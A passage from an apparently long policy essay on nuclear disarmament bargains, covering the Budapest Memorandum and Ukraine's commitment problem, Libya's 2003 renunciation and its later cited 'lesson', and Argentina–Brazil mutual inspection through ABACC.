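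The Russian and Ukrainian versions of the memorandum don't make this distinction, and both use the word for "guarantees" in their titles. The English text also alternates between "commitment" and "obligation", which might suggest that some promises were stronger than others, but the Russian and Ukrainian texts use only the word for "obligation". All three versions are equally valid. At the signing of the Trilateral Statement, Yeltsin told Clinton and Kravchuk that Ukraine would receive full guarantees of security, and that their signatures had legal, political and moral force.

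Ukrainians therefore had good reason to say that their country had received guarantees. But whichever word is used, none of the three versions commits the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine with troops or supply it with weapons. Budjeryn finds that Ukraine's leaders understood this when they signed, which is partly why the Rada added its own article on withdrawal.

The memorandum's legal status is less clear. E-International Relations' *Signed, Sealed and Irrelevant* quotes Budjeryn and the political analyst Andreas Umland, who describe it as high-level political commitments rather than a ratified, legally binding treaty. However, it took effect on signature, and Ukraine registered it with the United Nations, which published it in its treaty series. The question matters little in judging Russia's conduct, because the UN Charter already forbade Russia to attack Ukraine.

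### The commitment problem

Even if Yeltsin intended to keep Russia's promises to Ukraine, he could not control what Russia would do after he left office. This is the commitment problem, in which the stronger side cannot bind itself in advance not to exploit the weaker side after the weaker side disarms. The weaker side has to judge both the present offer and how the other side's incentives will change once the weapons are gone.

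A simple calculation shows why this is hard. Suppose an attack would cost Ukraine a loss L. Keeping the weapons costs k in upkeep, and the chance of attack is then r₁. If Ukraine disarms, it receives a payment T, and the chance of attack becomes r₂. The expected cost of staying armed is k + r₁L, and the expected cost of disarming is r₂L − T. Disarming is cheaper when:

T + k > (r₂ − r₁)L

As a hypothetical example, let L = 100, k = 3, T = 4 and r₁ = 2%. Staying armed then costs 3 + 2 = 5. If the risk after disarming, r₂, is 6%, disarming costs 6 − 4 = 2 and is the better choice. If r₂ is 15%, disarming costs 15 − 4 = 11 and staying armed is better. The two options cost the same when r₂ is 9%.

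The parties fix T when they sign, but r₂ depends on what Russian and Western leaders do over the following decades. In the early 1990s, a low estimate of r₂ was defensible. The US State Department's intelligence bureau had judged a war between Russia and Ukraine highly unlikely, even if Ukraine took control of the nuclear weapons on its soil. A government that accepted a risk of 6% in 1994 could not reopen the bargain if the risk later rose to 15%.

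The negotiators handled the same problem well for the uranium. They exchanged fuel for warheads in stages, so either side could stop if the other did, and Ukraine received its first fuel before it had given up most of its arsenal. They could not do the same for protection from invasion, because Russia could break its security promises at any time, including long after the last warheads arrived there in June 1996.

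A guarantee from Washington would have reduced the problem but not removed it, because the United States would still have had to decide whether to fight a nuclear power if Ukraine were attacked. Alliances make such promises more believable by stationing troops and headquarters where an attack would immediately involve them, but nobody offered Ukraine such deployments in 1994.

### The breaches of 2014 and 2022

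Budjeryn's *The Breach* reproduces a photograph from 4 June 1996 of the defence ministers of Ukraine, Russia and the United States planting sunflowers on the site of a destroyed missile silo near Pervomaisk. In 2009 the United States and Russia jointly confirmed that the assurances would remain valid (Polskie Radio, 2025). Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum in 2003, during a dispute with Russia over Tuzla Island. It did not do so in 2013 either, when Russia used trade sanctions to dissuade it from signing an association agreement with the European Union, although the memorandum's third paragraph forbade economic coercion.

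In early 2014 Russian troops without insignia seized Crimea, which Russia then annexed. A less successful Russian incursion in the eastern Donbas region led to a long war there. These actions broke the first two paragraphs of the memorandum. In March Ukraine called for consultations for the first time, but Russia refused to take part. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations on 2 October 2014, almost twenty years after signing it. On 24 February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

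Russian officials have denied that Russia broke the agreement. President Vladimir Putin suggested in March 2014 that, if there had been a revolution in Kyiv, Ukraine was a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. But a change of government does not cancel a state's agreements, and Russia had claimed the Soviet Union's treaty rights after a far greater change. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov has said that Russia promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The agreement's fifth paragraph is limited to nuclear weapons, but its second covers all force.

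Whether the United States and Britain also failed is more disputed. Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025) blames the memorandum's lack of an enforcement mechanism, which left Ukraine without recourse when its "guarantors" failed to act. That criticism of the memorandum is fair, but it is hard to find a paragraph that London and Washington broke in 2014 or 2022. They did not attack Ukraine or threaten its borders, and they took part in consultations. They later sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, which the memorandum did not require. They did not, however, meet the expectation that they would protect a country they had pressed to disarm.

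### Whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer had warned against the deal in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 1993. He argued that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces, and that no state, including the United States, would give it a meaningful security guarantee. He concluded that nuclear weapons were the only reliable way to deter Russia from trying to reconquer Ukraine. He also thought American pressure to disarm would fail because Ukraine was unlikely to hand its weapons to the state it feared most.

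He was right that nobody would guarantee Ukraine's security and that the danger from Russia was serious. He was wrong to expect Ukraine to keep the weapons, since within months Kravchuk agreed to hand them over. His claim about conventional forces has held up only in part. Those forces did not deter Russia in 2022, but with Western weapons Ukraine has kept its independence through more than four years of full-scale war.

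The security scholar Steven Miller argued against a Ukrainian deterrent in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Ukraine's foreign ministry had already rejected the idea in February 1993, telling the country's leaders that the benefits were dubious and that Ukraine would violate the non-proliferation regime and set a precedent for others. That July it added that isolation and sanctions would inevitably follow.

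In January 2014, six weeks before Russian troops moved into Crimea, Pifer argued in a Brookings article that keeping the weapons would have been impractical. He wrote that Soviet warheads had short shelf lives and that Ukraine could not refurbish them, build new ones or produce materials they needed, such as tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. At enormous cost, it might have kept a few weapons for a time, but doubts about their safety and reliability would have grown. He added that NATO and the European Union would have avoided close ties with Ukraine, leaving it to face Russia alone if the dispute with Moscow had become a crisis. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ukraine and the Misunderstood Budapest Memorandum* (2014), written just after the seizure of Crimea, also doubts that Ukraine had given up a usable asset.

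In the terms of the calculation above, Mearsheimer assumed that a nuclear Ukraine would face a very low risk of attack (r₁). His critics thought that both the upkeep, including the cost of isolation, and the risk would be high, the risk at least at first. Ukraine would have needed time to gain control of the weapons, and Russia would have had a strong motive to strike before it succeeded. If the risk of attack while armed were 8% instead of 2%, with the other numbers unchanged, the two options would come out equal even with a 15% risk after disarming (r₂). The war with Russia since 2014 is strong evidence about r₂ but very weak evidence about r₁, because Ukraine never tried to keep the weapons.

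Umland argues in the article quoted earlier that Ukraine would be a "much-feared nuclear power" today if it had kept and made operational even a fraction of the arsenal. This is probably true, but to do that Ukraine would have had to take control of the warheads, replace the ageing ones and survive economically while Russia and the United States both opposed it. Even Tolubko had conceded that Ukraine could not run a nuclear force alone.

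A more realistic alternative was to keep the SS-24s for a few more years, as Kuchma and Pavlychko proposed, and use them to bargain for a firmer promise. The Americans wanted the matter settled before the 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT indefinitely, so delay would have given Ukraine some leverage. But they had refused to give a guarantee since 1992, through two administrations, and Ukraine needed loans more urgently than the Americans needed its signature. Ukraine might have secured more money or clearer wording by waiting, but a commitment to fight Russia was much less likely.

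### Guarantees after Budapest

The war has changed how Ukrainian leaders speak about the bargain. On 19 February 2022, five days before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said at the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine was again asking for consultations under the memorandum. If they did not take place or brought no security, he said, Ukraine would have the right to doubt the whole package of decisions made in 1994, which included its promise to be a non-nuclear state. Ukraine has nonetheless remained in the NPT. On the memorandum's 31st anniversary, in December 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said the country no longer trusted "empty pledges".

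States without nuclear weapons have some defence against states with them. Ukraine has resisted Russia, and NATO's non-nuclear members rely on nuclear-armed allies. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine therefore goes too far in concluding that the invasions showed such states would have no defence. Ukraine was unusually exposed in 1994 because it had neither a deterrent nor an ally.

Ukraine now seeks the kind of security commitment it could not get when it gave up its nuclear weapons. According to the Quincy Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Russia–Ukraine Negotiations*, Kyiv has accepted, at least in practice, that it will not join NATO, and is working with the Trump administration on other security guarantees. *Ukraine's Security Guarantees*, by the Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian think tank, calls such guarantees both a cornerstone of any peace settlement and a major obstacle to one.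 Russia wants to limit the military support that would make the guarantees credible, and Ukraine has little reason to stop fighting without credible guarantees.

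## Giving up a program under pressure and reward: Libya

In December 2003 Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons program in return for an end to its isolation. Eight years later rebels with Western air support overthrew its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. Other governments now cite Libya, alongside Ukraine, as a warning against disarming. How good a warning it is depends on what Gaddafi had, why he gave it up, and whether keeping it would have saved him.

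Libya joined the NPT in 1975, and its safeguards agreement took effect in July 1980. From the early 1980s until the end of 2003, it broke that agreement by importing uranium and experimenting with it without telling the IAEA.

### What Libya had in 2003

The fullest account of the program is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which concluded nearly five years of inspections and interviews. Libya first tried to develop its own centrifuge with the help of a foreign expert, who left in 1992 without producing one that worked. In January 1984 a Libyan official also met A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who later ran a black market in nuclear technology. Khan had worked for the European enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s and based his first centrifuge on one of its designs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.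 He offered to sell Libya the technology, but the official thought it too demanding for the country.

Libya bought some designs and parts from Khan in 1991 and judged them poor value for money. The next year, a UN embargo left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. In 1995 Libya went back to Khan's network and bought far more. The table lists what Libya had by the end of 2003.

| Step towards a bomb | What Libya had | What was missing |
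|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 1,587 tonnes, as ore concentrate | Nothing |
| Turning it into uranium hexafluoride, the compound that feeds centrifuges | A Japanese-built plant, only partly assembled | The unit that makes the hexafluoride |
| A stock of hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes, bought from the network | Most of the 20 tonnes it had discussed buying |
| Enrichment with the older L-1 centrifuge | 20 machines, and most of the parts for 200 more | A complete cascade, meaning a linked chain of centrifuges |
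| Enrichment with the newer L-2 centrifuge | Two test machines, and many parts from an order for 10,000 | Every rotating part for the order |
| Plutonium | A Soviet-built research reactor and a trace of separated plutonium | A reprocessing plant |
| The weapon | Documents on design and manufacture | Anyone able to use them |

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) adds that the Japanese plant arrived without instructions for assembling or running it. The inspectors found the L-2 parts still in unopened boxes. Khan's network had ordered them from suppliers in 13 countries, including South Africa. Libya started assembling L-1 cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines in late 2000. It moved the equipment for secrecy in April 2002, before finishing any of the cascades, and said it had never put uranium into a centrifuge.

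Libya's tightest constraint was its supply of uranium hexafluoride. The formula used earlier for South Africa, with 0.30% U-235 left in the waste, gives about 1 kg of 90% uranium for every 218 kg of natural uranium. Libya's ore concentrate could therefore have yielded roughly 7,300 kg, enough for more than 130 bomb cores of the South African size, but Libya had no means of turning it into hexafluoride. The two tonnes of hexafluoride it had bought contained about 1,350 kg of uranium and would have yielded about 6 kg, a ninth of one core, even with working centrifuges. The full 20 tonnes would have been enough for one core.

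Libya received the weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002. Diplomats told the Taipei Times (2004) that the warhead drawings probably came from China and that Pakistan had sold them. Libyan officials said they had never checked whether the documents were any good. The IAEA called this "surprising" given how much Libya was spending on enrichment. Its inspectors then visited missile factories, technical institutes and universities, and concluded that Libya could neither design nor make the components of a nuclear weapon.

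These findings have the same weakness as those in South Africa. Libya had lost or never kept many of its records, and the timeline it gave the agency in December 2003 left out its dealings with Khan before 1995. The inspectors learned of those only in 2007, from members of the network. The agency called most of Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it used when it had too little information to confirm a claim but no credible evidence against it. Copies were also a problem because much of the network's information was electronic. Libya handed over two compact disks with drawings for both types of centrifuge, and said it had received no weapon designs in that form. The agency wrote that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove such statements.

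Libya had therefore not become able to build a bomb, or even to enrich uranium. It gave up equipment it had bought and the chance of getting that equipment to work. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who interviewed people involved in the program, calls the program "failing" in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. The order for 10,000 centrifuges still gave foreign governments good reason to worry, because Libya had enough oil income to keep paying until someone delivered the missing parts.

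### Sanctions, Lockerbie and the secret talks

Libya's isolation began with terrorism. SIPRI's *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* lists the main cases of the 1980s, including the killing of a British policewoman outside Libya's London embassy in 1984 and the bombing of a Berlin nightclub in April 1986. The United States imposed sanctions and, ten days after the Berlin bombing, sent aircraft to bomb Tripoli and Benghazi. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. When Libya refused to hand over two suspects, the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to the country in 1992 and added further sanctions in 1993.

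Gaddafi surrendered the suspects in April 1999 for trial by a Scottish court in the Netherlands, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. That year American and Libyan officials began to meet in secret, with Britain's help. Martin Indyk, who took part for the Clinton administration, later wrote that the Libyans had offered at the start to give up their weapons programs, and that the Americans had chosen to settle Lockerbie first. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay up to $10 million to the family of each victim. The UN permanently lifted its sanctions in September, but American sanctions remained.

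The talks about weapons had started again by then. In March 2003, days before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, Libyan envoys approached British intelligence and offered to discuss the programs. In early October, American and British officials had the ship *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port, where authorities seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Later that month, American and British specialists made their first trip to Libya to see its weapons sites, and they returned in December.

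On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was abandoning the program. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, welcomed the decision the same day. Libya agreed to disclose and dismantle its nuclear, chemical and biological programs, limit its missiles to a range of 300 km, admit inspectors at once and share what it knew about the black market, according to Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*. Before the end of the month Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, led a team through four nuclear sites, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004).

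Over about six weeks, from late January to early March 2004, the weapon documents, the conversion plant, all the centrifuge equipment and the hexafluoride in the smaller cylinders went to the United States. That March, a container of L-2 parts reached Libya. It had also been on the *BBC China*, but the Italian authorities had missed it. Libya reported the container and sent it out of the country. This is good evidence that the government meant what it had announced, because inspectors were not expecting the container.

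Libya's rewards came more slowly. Bush had said only that its good faith "will be returned". The first concession came in a March 2004 resolution, in which the IAEA's board found Libya in breach of its safeguards agreement but reported the breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting it. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions during 2004. It restored full diplomatic relations in 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Western oil companies returned. In April 2004 the Security Council expressed hope that disarming would "enhance the security of that country", but nobody promised to defend Gaddafi's government.

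### Why Gaddafi agreed

The Bush administration presented Libya's decision as a benefit of the war in Iraq. Some of the timing fits that account, since Libya made its approach as the invasion was about to begin and announced its decision six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. In September 2003, press reports quoted a spokesman for the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, as saying that Gaddafi had told Berlusconi he was afraid after seeing what had happened in Iraq.

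Fear of invasion cannot explain Libya's similar offer in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade it. Indyk argued in March 2004 that the Iraq war had not forced Gaddafi to give up the program, though as a former Clinton official he had a reason to credit the earlier talks. *The Libyan Debate*, a 2017 journal article, points out that the Bush administration made no explicit threat, set no deadline and showed only moderate urgency about Libya's weapons. Gaddafi may still have felt threatened by the war in Iraq.

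Ray Takeyh, a Middle East specialist, argued in a piece for the Center for American Progress that containment, sanctions and diplomacy had changed Libya's policy. Ploughshares says Gaddafi realised that he needed Western investment and markets to survive, and that his son Saif al-Islam reportedly urged him to make the deal. Sanctions had also hurt the program directly, for example by stranding equipment in Dubai.

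The timing weakens this explanation, because the pressure was easing while the program grew. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999. Libya ordered thousands of L-2 centrifuges after September 2000, and the parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002. If economic need alone had driven the decision, Libya would probably have given up the program in the mid-1990s, when the sanctions were at their tightest. Instead, it went back to Khan in 1995. The American sanctions are a better explanation, because once Libya had settled Lockerbie, its weapons programs were the largest remaining obstacle to getting those sanctions lifted.

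The main account of the long bargain with Libya, Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?*, traces three phases of American policy. Reagan's bombing and unilateral sanctions largely failed, the UN sanctions of the 1990s had mixed results, and the secret talks that began late in Clinton's presidency and continued under Bush succeeded. Jentleson and Whytock attribute this success to balancing credible pressure with limited demands and with rewards that followed each Libyan step. Libya's economic troubles had also made its elite more willing to pass that pressure on to Gaddafi.

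The limited demands were crucial. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter based on statements by Gaddafi, his son and his senior officials, argues that Libya had no room to bargain as long as Washington wanted to remove its government. Once the United States dropped that aim, it had to convince Gaddafi that disarming would keep him safe. Cirincione and Prasad's *One Year Later in Libya* (2004) praised the outcome for the same reason, as a way to end a program "by changing regime behavior rather than by changing the regime".

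The bargaining under way since 1999 does not by itself explain why Libya gave in when it did, or why it kept buying for its nuclear program while it talked. *The Libyan Debate* makes the first point its main objection to explanations based on ordinary diplomacy. Gaddafi was most likely hedging, since a half-built program was both a possible future weapon and something to trade. According to Anderson Peck, who draws on Braut-Hegghammer's book about Iraq and Libya, Libyan officials studied the costs and benefits of nuclear weapons from the late 1980s and came to see them as a "passive deterrent unable to yield positive results", but the government still returned to Khan.

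Both uses of the program lost value in 2003. The invasion of Iraq made an illegal weapons program more dangerous to own, and the Lockerbie settlement brought American trade within reach. The seizure of the *BBC China* then showed Libya that foreign intelligence services were watching its supplier. The Arms Control Association notes that the Bush administration gave the seizure some of the credit for Libya's decision, but the talks had begun seven months earlier. At most, the seizure hastened the decision and discouraged Libya from hiding equipment. The program was also easier to give up because its centrifuges did not work, and Gaddafi could exchange them for an end to sanctions that were effective.

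### The "lesson of Libya"

Those who cite Libya as a warning usually compress an argument with four parts:

1. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program.
2. Western air power then helped to overthrow him.
3. He would have survived if he had finished the program.
4. Other rulers have noticed, and will not repeat his mistake.

The first statement is true but exaggerates the sacrifice. North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, went further in 2016, writing that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had both met destruction after "giving up nuclear programs of their own accord", according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. That is wrong about Iraq, whose program ended because the country lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept UN inspectors.

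An uprising began in Libya in February 2011, and by mid-March Gaddafi's forces were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary means" to protect civilians. Two days later American, British and French forces began air and missile strikes, and NATO then ran a seven-month campaign. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

Writers disagree about the intervention's purpose. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013) argues that the uprising was violent from the start, that Gaddafi did not target civilians, and that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow him and made the war about six times longer. *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016) answers that at least 1,000 people had died before the first strike. This dispute matters more for judging NATO than for another ruler deciding whether to disarm. Even a purely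 humanitarian intervention would have shown that the 2003 deal did not protect Gaddafi if he turned his army on his own people. Britain and the United States had new leaders by 2011, and neither country considered itself bound to keep him in power. Libya had the same commitment problem as Ukraine, but without a written promise.

Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) that states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya, but she adds that Libya's program had failed repeatedly for three decades. To have a weapon by 2011, Libya would have had to obtain the rotating parts for its centrifuges, build a uranium hexafluoride plant, run thousands of centrifuges and find weapon designers, all within about seven years. It would have had to do this while American and British intelligence followed its purchases, and without its supplier,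 Khan, who confessed in February 2004 and whose network fell apart.

Nuclear weapons would not have stopped the uprising, just as South Africa's were useless against a revolt at home. At most they would have kept foreign aircraft away while Gaddafi's army fought the rebels. The chance that finishing the program would have saved him is the product of three probabilities: that Libya would have had usable weapons by 2011, that these would have deterred the intervention, and that he would then have won the civil war. Hypothetical values of 10%, 80% and 75% give 6%, and raising the first to 50% gives 30%. The argument depends most on how likely Libya was to succeed, and the IAEA's findings suggest it was very unlikely. Gaddafi would have had to weigh this small chance against more years of American sanctions and the risk of attack before the weapons were ready.

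### What North Korea and Iran have said

The fourth statement is about what other rulers believe, so it could be true even if the third is false. Two governments have publicly said they drew the lesson. In March 2011, days after the bombing began, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Gaddafi had surrendered his equipment while Iran had increased its nuclear efforts. North Korea called the 2003 deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". Both statements appear in the Stimson Center's article.

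In 2018 the American national security adviser, John Bolton, offered Libya as the model for disarming North Korea. He meant the quick removal of equipment in 2004, but North Korean officials took it as a reference to Gaddafi's death and threatened to cancel a planned summit. Some American analysts also criticised Bolton's suggestion, according to the publisher's introduction to *Intelligence and Policy Community Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2018), a history by a former member of Bush's National Security Council staff.

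North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons by 2009, so Libya cannot be the reason it built them. Libya may be a reason for keeping them, or a convenient way of defending a choice already made, and public statements alone are not enough to tell which. More recently Kim Jong Un has pointed to Iran. In March 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran on 28 February, he said that "the present situation clearly proves" North Korea had been right to reject American "sweet talk", and he called its nuclear status irreversible (Ada Derana's *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision* (2026)). In June he told his party's Central Committee that expanding the nuclear forces was the right course, according to The News International's *Kim Jong Un defends North Korea's nuclear status* (2026).

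Iran fits the lesson less neatly. In 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death, it accepted strict limits on its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, so its leaders did not reject every nuclear bargain. But unlike Gaddafi, they kept their centrifuge plants. The 2026 war also complicates the lesson, because Iran had kept an advanced program without building a bomb and the United States still attacked the country. President Trump said he ordered the attack to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. A ruler could conclude that an unfinished program is more dangerous than none.

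Iranian officials still say they do not want the bomb. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi repeated this in 2026 (Kurdistan24's *Araghchi Says Iran Opposes Nuclear Weapons, Pledges Hormuz Security*). In early October, foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said American threats would make Iran "more determined" to strengthen its defences but that it remained bound by the NPT (The Tribune's *US greatest threat to nuclear non-proliferation regime*).

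The sharpest dispute is over Libya's first step, sending its nuclear material abroad. A senior American official said in 2026 that Iran had agreed, under a proposed memorandum, to get rid of its enriched uranium and close nuclear sites, and would receive benefits only after inspectors verified each step (Iran Herald's *Iran committing indefinitely to never procure or develop nuclear weapons*). But the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has insisted that the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). An article on the Greek news site enikos.gr, *Ιράν* ("Iran"), attributes this refusal to Gaddafi's fate, but that is the outlet's interpretation, not an Iranian official's statement. On 28 October 2026, International Business Times' *Qatar Presented Iran a New Proposal to End the War* quoted a senior Iranian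 official who dismissed the latest plan as "not an offer" and ruled out any flexibility on nuclear policy.

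## Mutual inspection: Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were rivals of roughly similar strength, and neither had built a bomb. Each gave the other access to nuclear plants it had kept secret, and their system of mutual inspection has now lasted 35 years. Libya and Ukraine, by contrast, made their bargains with stronger states, which could go back on their promises once the equipment or warheads were gone.

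Both countries had refused to join the NPT and stayed outside the full obligations of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Their governments thought the treaties would keep them permanently behind the states that already had the bomb. Generals ruled Brazil until 1985 and Argentina from 1976 to 1983, and the two armies planned for war against each other. Their worst quarrel was over Itaipu, a huge hydroelectric dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River just upstream of Argentina.

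Much of the evidence about the nuclear side of this rivalry comes from a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012. Over three days, researchers showed declassified cables to seven former officials and questioned them together, a method known as critical oral history. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler published the transcript in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015). They warn that the former officials tended to describe the cooperation as smoother than the documents show.

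### Two programs outside inspection

In 1975 West Germany agreed to build eight nuclear power stations in Brazil and to transfer technology for enriching uranium. The United States objected. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that would not accept inspection of all their plants, and American officials persuaded West Germany to hold back the sensitive technology. They also suspended fuel shipments for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru. Argentina and Brazil each decided they could not rely on foreign suppliers and set out to enrich uranium themselves.

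Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) built its enrichment plant in secret at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The military government announced it in November 1983, three weeks before an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which takes a great deal of electricity because compressors must push uranium gas through porous barriers. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires studied the plant's power supply and concluded that it was too small for enrichment on a significant scale. CNEA had also begun a pilot plant to separate plutonium at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, in 1979.

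Brazil's secret effort, known as the parallel program, also began in 1979. The army, navy and air force each had its own laboratories, staff and budget. Brazil paid for much of the work by trading uranium ore concentrate for Iraqi oil. It bought centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe and a small amount of highly enriched uranium from China. In September 1987 the government announced that Brazil could make low-enriched uranium.

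The strongest sign of military intent was at an air force site in the Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had drilled shafts there for nuclear tests. The Brazilian government told Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who had worked on nuclear matters at Brazil's National Security Council, visited the site in 1984 and 1985. He told the Rio meeting that he had seen no equipment for either purpose, and that any hole drilled there struck water.

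Castro Neves also confirmed that the air force minister, Délio Jardim de Mattos, had proposed a nuclear explosion for 14 March 1985, the day before a civilian president was due to take office. Délio wanted to show what the military government had achieved. He acknowledged in his paper that Brazil could not make the material, so he suggested using the Chinese uranium, which was enriched to 93% and meant for research reactors. Castro Neves remembered one small container and doubted that it held enough. Each South African bomb had needed 55 kg. Castro Neves had heard that President João Figueiredo called the idea "Délio's madness" and told his staff to forget it.

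### Whether either government wanted a bomb

Senior figures in both countries made statements that alarmed outsiders. In 1979 Carlos Castro Madero, the head of CNEA, told reporters that Argentina could build a nuclear weapon if it wanted. In September 1985 a Brazilian newspaper quoted the army minister, Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, as favouring a Brazilian nuclear weapon. In September 1990 José Goldemberg, who was in charge of science policy under President Fernando Collor, revealed that the armed forces had given Collor a secret 50-page plan for a nuclear weapons program.

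Most of the later evidence suggests that neither government adopted such a plan. The CIA reported in October 1983 that it had no evidence of a weapons program in Brazil. Americas Quarterly (2015) concludes that neither country was close to a full program and that foreign intelligence agencies overestimated both. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that the Brazilian officers who wanted a bomb never gained much influence. The navy, which won the contest for money and control, argued against weapons and wanted nuclear technology for submarine engines.

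Part of the dispute is about what counts as seeking a bomb. Argentina and Brazil both insisted on their right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", which were also the stated aim of South Africa's early research. A device built for construction work can also serve as a bomb, so both governments could keep the option of a weapon open without ordering one, and they did so until 1990.

The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes the relationship as a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one. This description is convincing for the two governments as a whole, but less so for the Brazilian air force. Six of the seven witnesses in Rio were diplomats, and the seventh was a retired Argentine naval officer. Nobody from the Brazilian armed forces or Brazil's nuclear commission was there to explain the shafts or the minister's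 proposal.

Argentina and Brazil therefore gave up much less than South Africa did. They had no bombs to dismantle, and both kept their enrichment technology, though they could no longer develop it without inspection.

### From secret plants to open ones

In 1977, US congressman Paul Findley suggested that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities. He thought this might calm American suspicions even if both stayed outside the NPT. The Argentines were interested, but the Brazilian foreign ministry rejected the idea at once. Officials had tried several times since 1967 to draft a nuclear agreement between the two countries, and Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, had ruled out progress until the countries settled their dispute over the Itaipu dam.

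Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute over dams on the Paraná River in October 1979. In May 1980 President João Figueiredo went to Buenos Aires, the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935, and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation with General Jorge Videla. The agreement provided for joint work but not inspections. It gave the two nuclear agencies a formal reason to meet, and their heads already knew each other from the IAEA's board.

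Argentina then set a useful precedent by telling Brazil about the Pilcaniyeu plant before announcing it in 1983. Its president wrote to Figueiredo so that Brazil would not learn of the plant from the press. The plan partly failed because *Folha de São Paulo* soon obtained the letter, but Brazilian officials appreciated the gesture.

In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, informally proposed that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry could not win support from the rest of the government and had to withdraw the offer. Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections early in 1985, and Brazil refused. That October Brazilian military aircraft left their planned route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. Alfonsín knew about the flights when he met José Sarney, Brazil's first civilian president in two decades, at Iguaçu the following month. The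 two presidents visited the Itaipu dam, which Argentina had opposed for twelve years. They declared their nuclear programs peaceful and set up a joint working group on nuclear policy, which Brazil had offered as an alternative to inspections.

The presidents then showed each other their secret plants. Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. That September he sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to tell Alfonsín about Brazil's enrichment before the public announcement. In April 1988 Alfonsín toured Aramar, the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre in the state of São Paulo, and in November Sarney visited Ezeiza. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, had advised Sarney against inviting Alfonsín, fearing that one visit would lead to demands for more.

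A presidential tour of an enrichment plant proves very little, since nobody measures any uranium. But after the tours, neither government could treat its plant's existence as a secret, and each had set a standard that the other expected it to meet. Ricupero thought it also mattered that Brazil had caught up. Once both countries could enrich uranium, he said, it was "as if we had tied the game", and Brazilian nuclear officials found it easier to accept limits.

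The formal commitments followed quickly:

- In October 1988 Brazil's new constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes.
- In November 1990 Collor and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, agreed to a common system of accounting for nuclear material, and the two countries renounced peaceful nuclear explosions.
- On 18 July 1991, at Guadalajara in Mexico, they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).
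- In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that put all nuclear material in both countries under international safeguards.
- In 1994 both brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force for themselves.
- Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### Why they opened up

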